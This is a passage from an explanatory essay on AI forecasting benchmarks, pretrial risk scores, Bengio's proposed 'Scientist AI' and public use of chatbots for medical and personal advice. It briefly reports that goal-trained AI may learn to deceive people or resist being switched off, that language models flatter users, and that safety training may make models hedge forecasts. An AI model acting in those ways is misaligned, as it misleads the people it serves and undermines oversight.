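The articles improved the score by 0.020. The extra training, on examples of reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's, improved it by another 0.007. The full system still trailed the crowd, partly because its forecasts were too cautious. They improved more slowly than the crowd's as the evidence became more decisive, and they were rarely very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

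Those models are now old, but *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a similar test of eight recent ones. Each model answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, once from memory and again after searching only material published before that date. The table gives the Brier Index for four of the models.

| Model | From memory | With research | Gain |
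|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 finished with almost the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate from memory but opened less than one page per question, while Kimi K3 started near 50 and read far more. Across the eight models, the gain from research was closely related to the number of pages read, but not to accuracy from memory. Someone trying to improve Claude Opus 5.5 might start by making it read more, which is not clear from the final score alone.

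A model that answers from memory still uses evidence, because it learned facts in training. A model with older training data could do badly on this part of the test even if it reasoned well.

### The same documents with different models

Comparing how well models weigh evidence requires giving them all the same material. This is difficult on the live web, where pages change and the answers eventually appear. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions that had already been settled and paired each with a frozen archive of tens of thousands of web pages, a method they call "pastcasting". Models can search the archive as if the outcome were still unknown, and researchers can repeat the test with one thing changed.

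The team works at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses a second edition of the benchmark to separate research from judgment directly. Four models answered 1,417 questions from October 2025. In one test, each model did its own research in the archive. In another, all four received the same research summaries and could not search.

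| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus led when each model did its own research, but Gemini led when they all read the same evidence, so Opus's advantage seems to have come from its research. Opus's lead was statistically significant. Gemini's lead is less certain, because the paper compares the scores in the right-hand column with a separate benchmark forecast instead of with one another.

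Missing evidence does not explain all of Opus's decline. A Brier score combines calibration, or how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies, with refinement, or how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that do not:

Brier score = baseline + calibration error − refinement

The baseline is the score from always forecasting the overall share of events that happened. It is about 0.199, based on the published figures. When Opus did its own research, its score was 0.199 (baseline) + 0.005 (calibration error) − 0.073 (refinement) = 0.131. With the summaries, its refinement fell by 0.012, which may be due to missing facts, but its calibration error also rose by 0.010. All four models were less well calibrated with the summaries, and Liptay and colleagues do not know why.

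Calibration matters to anyone who sets their own decision threshold. A patient who would treat an infection if its probability were at least 33% needs a 20% forecast to mean a 20% chance. But good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. Grok had the best calibration of the four models when it did its own research, and the worst accuracy. A weather forecaster could also be well calibrated but inaccurate by giving London's average chance of rain every day.

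In two further comparisons, the models received the same summaries, so only how they weighed the evidence could differ. Adding forecasting tips to the instructions improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.129. The previous version of Gemini scored 0.138 with the same tips. Both differences were about as large as Opus's lead over Gemini in the research test, so better judgment can matter as much as better searching.

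### Missing evidence and poor weighing

Individual forecasts show how the two failures differ. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Opus gave this a 72% chance, relying on the union president's warning that the next phase would be "total". No such strike followed. Opus had already read the fact it needed, that the union would meet again before deciding, but dropped it from its final reasoning.

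Another question was whether the lower house of Brazil's congress would pass a long-delayed environmental bill. Opus ran 17 searches about the bill's progress but none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to hurry. It forecast 30%, and the bill passed. Missing the summit probably wasn't the main reason for the low forecast, because when the researchers ran Opus again, it found the summit and still forecast only 35%. FutureSearch's own, more accurate agent forecast 70%.

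A model can score badly without making either mistake, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in only 24.

Wang and colleagues found that research corrected bad forecasts much more often than it spoiled good ones. When the eight models forecast from memory, their average Brier score was worse than 0.25 on 117 of the 287 questions. Research corrected 41 of these forecasts and left the other 76, about two-thirds, uncorrected. It spoiled 11 of the forecasts on the remaining 170 questions.

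The models' research records suggest several reasons. Some models relied on a launch date from social media over a newer official statement. Others applied a fact about one coin's production to a different coin. In a third case, almost every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models found those forecasts and repeated their mistake. More of the same coverage would not have helped.

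*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides the error statistically, splitting differences in Brier scores into bias, information and noise. Models trained with different rewards improved in different ways, and the one trained on the Brier score improved mostly on information. In this method, "information" means how strongly the forecasts track outcomes, so a model that ignores a decisive document can look like one that never received it. *WorldReasoner* (2026) comes closer to separating these cases by scoring a model's sources and its recall of key events as well as its forecasts. It warns against ranking models on how these scores differ between right and wrong forecasts, because few questions remained after it removed those whose answers the models might already have known.

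### Market prices and skilled humans

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how models use someone else's assessment. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the current price or crowd forecast combines many people's views. The institute runs its own baseline models on these questions twice, once with that number in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compares the results.

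| Forecaster | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |

Seeing the price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have done better still by repeating it. The radiologists who gave an accurate AI too little weight made a similar mistake. A leaderboard that reported only the 68.1 could make the models look like good judges when most of their accuracy came from the price. Dominus also examined 527 sets of forecasts, most of them from AI systems. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

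In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions.

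The forecasting platform Metaculus compares humans and AI on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, it hid the human forecasts so that bots could not copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

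None of these contests with humans holds the evidence fixed. People and bots do their own research, so a bot could match a person's score by reading more, even if the person has better judgment.

### Knowing more and guessing more

A forecaster has to give a probability even when there is little evidence, but someone who wants only facts may prefer an adviser that says when it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, which models can answer from memory or decline.

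The test reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate because the second measure excludes the questions it answered correctly. Accuracy depends mainly on how much information a model has learned, and the hallucination rate on how often it answers when it lacks the information.

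Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the board, at 68%. Its overall index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have been wrong on 22% of the questions. The table compares it with an invented model that has less knowledge but rarely guesses, and counts every question a model got neither right nor wrong as declined.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Invented cautious model |
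|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 50 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Declined | 10 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 4% |
| Index | 46 | 48 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 24% | 4% |

The two have nearly the same index but suit different people. A lawyer who checks every answer against the statute would get more from Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who can't check would have to accept that about a quarter of its answers to questions like these are wrong.

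The index also contains a value judgment. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 80%. Claude Fable 5.1 would then score 68 − 4 × 22 = −20, and the cautious model would score 42. Even an AI that provides only facts therefore needs a threshold for how sure it must be before answering.

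When this test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54. But the test measures what models remember, so its scores are weak evidence of how well they find and select sources when they can search.

### Where the separation breaks down

Searching requires judgment. Opus didn't look up the climate summit because it had not considered why Brazil's government might want the bill passed. A score for research therefore partly measures reasoning. Supplying the documents avoids this problem for the model being tested, but a person or another model still has to choose them. In the system by Halawi and colleagues, an older model, GPT-3.5, rated the articles for relevance and summarised them for GPT-4. A fixed set of documents also puts a model at a disadvantage if it would have searched for different ones.

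A research score also depends on the particular combination of model and tools. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when it ran in its developer's own agent software, with the same prompt and questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve significantly from the same kind of change.

Later information can also leak into a test about the past. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that search engines' date filters fail to block some of this information, for instance when an old page has been updated. Wang and colleagues had a separate model screen each web page, and it withheld 16% of them. Their archive of pages captured before the forecast date alone produced about four-fifths of the total gain, so leaks cannot explain most of the benefit of research.

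Training data can leak answers as well. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, seemed to have information about their 2025 questions that nobody could have had at the time. In the third edition of the benchmark, the best single model was Claude Opus 5, with a Brier score of 0.116 on yes-or-no questions. Its training data ran to May 2026, about when the questions were posed. FutureSearch tested it on five events from that month, and it got none right. The company found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes, but notes that more recent news in its training data could still have helped it search.

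Even a clean test may miss differences between forecasts that matter to people's decisions. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 3% and 0.3% get almost the same Brier score, but a city might evacuate people living below a damaged dam if the risk of failure were 3% and not if it were 0.3%.

Recommendations are harder to score because they depend on what would happen under each option. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still an open question whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A president who imposes sanctions never learns what would have happened without them, so no one can score the forecast for that option.

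## Pretrial risk scores and the values inside a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, US judges often take only minutes to decide whether to jail the person before trial. They have to estimate whether the person will return to court and avoid another arrest, and decide how much risk justifies jail, money bail or supervision. A judge who jails someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Many courts give judges a risk score to help with the estimate and a separate table of recommendations, written by different people, to help with the decision.

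### A national score and a local table

The best-known score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Arizona Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists its nine inputs:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- past misdemeanour convictions
- past felony convictions
- past violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
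- older missed court dates
- any past sentence to jail or prison

A fixed formula turns these facts into points. For the risk of a new arrest, a past felony conviction adds one point and a past jail or prison sentence adds two, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The formula converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. It produces a similar score for the risk of missing court, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. The flag comes on at four points out of seven.

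Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) bars courts from combining the three results into one and requires each report to list the nine facts as well, so a judge can see both the evidence and the assessment.

Recommendations come from a separate table, not from the scores themselves. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks each jurisdiction to write its own table, with help from judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victim services. A grid assigns a release level to each pair of scores, and a list sets out what each level involves, such as monthly check-ins. Jail is not in the grid because judges use the grid only after deciding to release someone.

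Different places can attach different conditions to the same scores. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a formula that recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. The guide's sample tables leave out money bail because good studies have not shown that it improves court attendance or safety.

PSA scores of 1 to 6 rank defendants but don't give the probabilities that the people who write the table need. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, about 90% of people with the lowest scores succeeded on release. A county that has just adopted the tool does not know its own rates, so its officials need to collect local results before they can apply a decision threshold as the patients in the antibiotics example could.

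The separation can also disappear before the advice reaches the judge. The *PSA Scoring App* builds the local table into the scoring software. In Dane County, the judge received the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation on one printout.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of that printout, the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total.

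The printout had almost no effect on how many people had to post cash bail, but counts in the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show that it affected which people had to.

| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
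| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges became stricter when the recommendation was strict and more lenient when it was lenient, and the two changes cancelled out in the total. There was also suggestive evidence that, with the printout, judges were more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, although the PSA ignores sex.

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations were right. That is hard to establish because nobody can observe how people who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation to address this problem. Because the printouts were assigned to cases at random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of those people received a signature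 bond in the group with the printout, fewer of them had to post bail needlessly.

In the first version of the data, the share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new offence was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new offence fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, a change that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement, but a real change of several points could go undetected in a sample of this size.

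They then found that replacing the judge with the recommendation would have led to more needless bail. On their estimates, the judges' decisions were clearly better for anyone who considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence. A ratio of 1.78 means imposing bail only when the risk of a new offence is above 1.78/2.78, or 64%. For someone who would impose bail at a lower risk than that, the data do not show whether the judges' decisions or the recommendations were better.

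This tests the recommendation and provides little evidence about the scores. A county could get more lenient recommendations from the same scores by editing its table. Imai and colleagues likewise found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county puts great weight on preventing new offences and missed hearings. An evaluator who concluded from this that the PSA predicts badly would be blaming the national developers for a choice that local officials made.

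The trial cannot separate the effects of the scores from those of the recommendation, because judges received both or neither. Its small overall effect is typical. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on such tools in *Man and Machine* and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Kentucky adds a default

Kentucky offers a cleaner test, because its judges had risk levels before they had recommendations. A state tool, not the PSA, scored each defendant from 0 to 24. Court officers told judges over the phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Risk was still calculated the same way, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

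Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. High-risk defendants served as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Compared with that group, bail without money rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Some of the rise may have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, the recommendation alone increased bail without money by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. It also increased bail without money by about 15 percentage points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the risk level could give judges almost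 no new information.

The cut-off of 14 points was a policy choice. Before the law, 32% of defendants received bail without money. Recommending it only for scores below 4 would have preserved that rate, but the legislature's cut-off covered 90% of cases.

Even so, the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Albright found a larger effect on whether judges demanded money. The two results are compatible because some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway.

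### A recommendation that changes the costs

Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the decisions of Kentucky's judges, even if they already knew the risk, because it reduced their exposure to blame. A judge who releases someone without bail takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but can share it with the legislature if the law recommended the release.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a closely related effect, in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it goes against the recommendation. Suppose jailing someone needlessly is a loss of 1 and releasing someone who then misbehaves is a loss of 2. A judge with no recommendation should jail anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Now suppose criticism adds 2 to the loss from a bad release when the algorithm recommended jail, and 1 to the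 loss from a needless jailing when it recommended release.

| Recommendation | Risk above which the judge jails |
|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + 2) = 33% |
| Jail | 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 20% |
| Release | (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 2) = 50% |

Suppose a judge considers everything, including the algorithm's recommendation, and estimates a defendant's risk at 25%. Release has an expected loss to society of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and jail has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so release is better. But if the algorithm recommended jail, the judge personally faces an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1 from release, and so jails the defendant. The recommendation has made the decision worse even though the judge's estimate of the risk is correct.

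McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. This is clearest when the algorithm has no information that the judge lacks, because the recommendation then adds only pressure. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem applies only when receiving a signal leaves a person's preferences unchanged.

In the model, the best recommendation is generally different from the decision the algorithm would make on its own. If judges are too afraid to overrule a recommendation of jail, the algorithm should recommend jail less often. It can also return "don't know" in borderline cases, which loses some information but lets judges act on what they have seen in court. Showing only a risk score doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge may read a high score as an instruction to jail.

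Evidence from elections fits the idea that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Other explanations are possible in Kentucky, where the recommendation came from a statute. Some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature, and others to avoid having to give a reason for departing from it.

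The model also assumes that the judge weighed the possible errors correctly to begin with. Kentucky's legislators evidently thought that judges demanded money too often, so they would have wanted a recommendation to shift the threshold. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges in the courts they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Pressure to comply could improve decisions in those courts. Whether the pressure distorts or corrects decisions depends on who is entitled to set the threshold, which cannot be determined from accuracy data.

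### Can an adviser report without deciding?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert can supply the assessment and leave all the value judgments to someone else. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that this is impossible. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

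The PSA flags a defendant for violence at four points or more. Whoever set that cut-off decided how much evidence was enough to call a person a danger. Raising it to five would spare some harmless people the label but miss some dangerous ones.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let each user decide how to act on it. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A probability of safety high enough for vaccinating pets may be too low for vaccinating children, so a scientist who just declares the batch "safe" cannot serve both users.

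Following Jeffrey's advice would mean dropping the PSA's flag and reporting how often people with each number of points were later arrested for violence. This would remove the cut-off from the assessment and give county officials the percentages they lack when they write their first table.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that announcing a probability of 20% means accepting the claim that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief is the same as accepting a claim about it. Rudner has a point about risk scores, because someone had to decide that the formula was good enough to use. But this decision is easier to check than the choice of a cut-off. If 20% of the people given a 20% risk of arrest are later arrested, the formula has passed a test that does not depend on how anyone weighs jail against crime.

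Later critics looked at the choices made before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. Experts disagreed about whether some slides showed tumours. Calling the doubtful ones cancerous makes the chemical look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while calling them benign risks harm to the public. Any probability calculated from the slides already reflects that choice.

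Risk scores involve several choices of this kind. The table shows which of them Jeffrey's proposal would remove and which could be checked against later results.

| Choice | Would reporting a probability remove it? | Could later results check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which release conditions go with which scores | Yes | Only once someone has weighed the harms |
| Four points for a violence flag | Yes | Only once someone has weighed the harms |
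| How many points each fact adds | No | Yes |
| Leaving out sex and juvenile records | No | Its effect on accuracy, but not whether it is fair |
| Counting arrests as the outcome | No | No, because undetected crimes leave no record |

The choice of outcome is the hardest to defend as neutral. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) describes the score as measuring "new criminal activity", while Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes it as measuring "new criminal arrest". If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, people in the two neighbourhoods can have different chances of arrest for the same behaviour, so even a score that predicts arrests perfectly can misjudge who commits crimes.

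Gregor Betz argues in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that experts can often avoid such problems by hedging until their claims are beyond reasonable doubt. Saying "arrest" instead of "crime" is a hedge of this kind because it claims less. But a judge wants to know about crime, so the hedge leaves the judge to guess how well arrests measure it.

Douglas is right that the PSA's scores contain values, but that doesn't mean a court should stop separating the scores from the recommendation. The values in the two differ in who chooses them and how much depends on them. Moving Kentucky's cut-off from 14 points to 4 would have withdrawn the recommendation of leniency from more than half of all defendants without changing anyone's score. Local officials should make choices like that openly. They cannot do much about the choice to count arrests, but they can insist that the score's label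 include the word "arrest". Douglas also accepts that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but should not replace the evidence.

### The same decision for different reasons

The reasons that come with a recommendation can also contain values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care about this. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask.

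For someone who puts friendship above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | It shows you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It helps your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

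Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values for the opposite of the decision they favoured. But when two advisers both recommended the favoured decision, participants chose the one with matching reasons no more often than the other, so a preference for shared reasons alone does not explain the result. They may have wanted an alternative they could take seriously. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" advice.

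The result is still a reason not to judge a recommendation by how often people agree with it. Someone who goes to the party out of friendship gets the right answer from an adviser that bases its advice on reputation, but would get the wrong one if the friend were unpopular. A judge and an algorithm could likewise agree on release for incompatible reasons, and an agreement rate like the one from Dane County would not reveal the difference.

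### An AI that estimates but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a report-only adviser to very powerful AI. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, and gives less confident answers where the theories disagree. The system would have no goals of its own in the world and take no actions in it.

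The rationale is mainly safety. An AI trained to achieve goals may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off, because both can help it succeed. An AI trained to please people may tell them what they want to hear. A system trained only to explain and predict should have neither incentive. Sherman Kent's rule that intelligence analysts should not recommend policies had a similar purpose.

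Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AIs. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The guardrail has the same structure as the PSA and its local table, so people still have to choose a threshold. Suppose an action would bring a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 9,999 if it is not. The guardrail should block it if the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. Someone who puts the loss at 99 would allow it up to a chance of 1 in 100. The system's estimate of the chance of harm cannot show which loss figure is right. People also have to define "harm", just as they chose arrests for the PSA. The estimates would also be hard to check. A county can compare its scores with thousands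 of ordinary outcomes, but nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to find out whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 should have been 1 in 1,000.

A user could also easily build an agent from the Scientist AI, even though it only answers questions. The user could ask which plan is most likely to achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out the plan, report the result and ask again. The design alone cannot prevent this, so there would need to be rules about who may use the system and how.

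A prediction can influence events even if nobody automates the response. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 60% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, but the answer is less useful to a customer who knows that others have seen the prediction. Kentucky suggests that if officials expect blame for ignoring a high estimate, the estimate may come to determine their decisions even when the system recommends nothing.

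People may not settle for an AI that only advises. Park and colleagues asked participants to imagine using the three advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them, so they were warier of an AI that acts but still chose one most of the time. The choices were hypothetical and mostly about everyday tasks, but they suggest that developers who build only advisers would leave much of the demand to developers who build agents. The guardrail is partly a response to this, since it is based on the assumption that agents will exist.

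## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical and personal advice

A chatbot puts its information and recommendations in one message, whereas a court can print a risk score and a recommendation on separate lines because different people wrote them. The person reading the chatbot's message often has no training in the subject. Experiments on medical questions measure how much of a chatbot's knowledge reaches the user, and studies of personal advice look at how much of the decision the user hands over to the chatbot.

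### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

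Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and all three models are now old.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about equally well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

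Naming a condition is an assessment, and choosing a level of care is a recommendation. The models' scores on the two are not directly comparable, because any condition on a list counted as correct, but only one of the five levels of care did. The scoring also assumed that one level of care was right for everyone with the same symptoms, but the antibiotics example shows that this need not be true.

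### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions each chatbot had mentioned, which shows where the relevant ones dropped out.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 68.6% (average of the three models) |
| Person's final answer | Under 34.5% |

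The first drop suggests that the chatbots did not get all the facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The second, larger drop happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, adds that the chatbots' replies often mixed good and poor recommendations.

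The remaining failure is recommending the wrong action. Even when given every fact in the scenario, GPT-4o chose the wrong level of care 35% of the time and Llama 3 51% of the time. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

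Each failure needs a different remedy. A chatbot that misses facts should ask more questions. If users overlook the right condition, the chatbot should make clear which of its suggestions matters most. A chatbot that has all the facts and still sends people to the wrong place needs better judgment about urgency. Developers can't tell from the users' final score of roughly 43% which failure to work on.

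Tests without human users did not reveal the problem either. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did alone, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

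Microsoft's results suggest that newer models are much better at diagnosis, but better diagnosis would not make users describe their symptoms more fully. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap between the information a model can provide and what its users get from it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a follow-up to a different test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, reports that how researchers present a case affects how often a model appears to misjudge its urgency. The follow-up had no human participants, so it can't show whether newer models have closed the gap.

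### Most people say they follow the advice

The people in the medical experiment often failed to use what the chatbot told them, but people seem readier to act on a chatbot's advice about personal problems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies instead.

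Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that people report following even casual suggestions. But 62% of people with the most severe problems also said they had followed the advice, and higher stakes did not make people significantly less likely to do so.

The advice lowered people's well-being for a time, and at the follow-up the researchers detected no lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. The advice was also rarely dangerous. About 1% of participants would have received a harmful reply if the researchers had not filtered those replies out.

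The researchers instructed GPT-4o to suggest specific actions in some groups and to keep its advice general in others. This made no reliable difference to how many people followed the advice. But the instruction only slightly changed how many suggestions the model made, so the trial is a weak test of what would happen if a chatbot stopped making recommendations.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. It also cites evidence that language models flatter the person asking more than human advisers do. Flattery is a particular problem in relationship advice, because the user gives only one side of the story and may already favour an answer.

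### Handing over values and actions

Self-reports do not show how much of a decision someone left to the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Language models, not the researchers, read and rated each conversation and produced anonymous summaries of common patterns.

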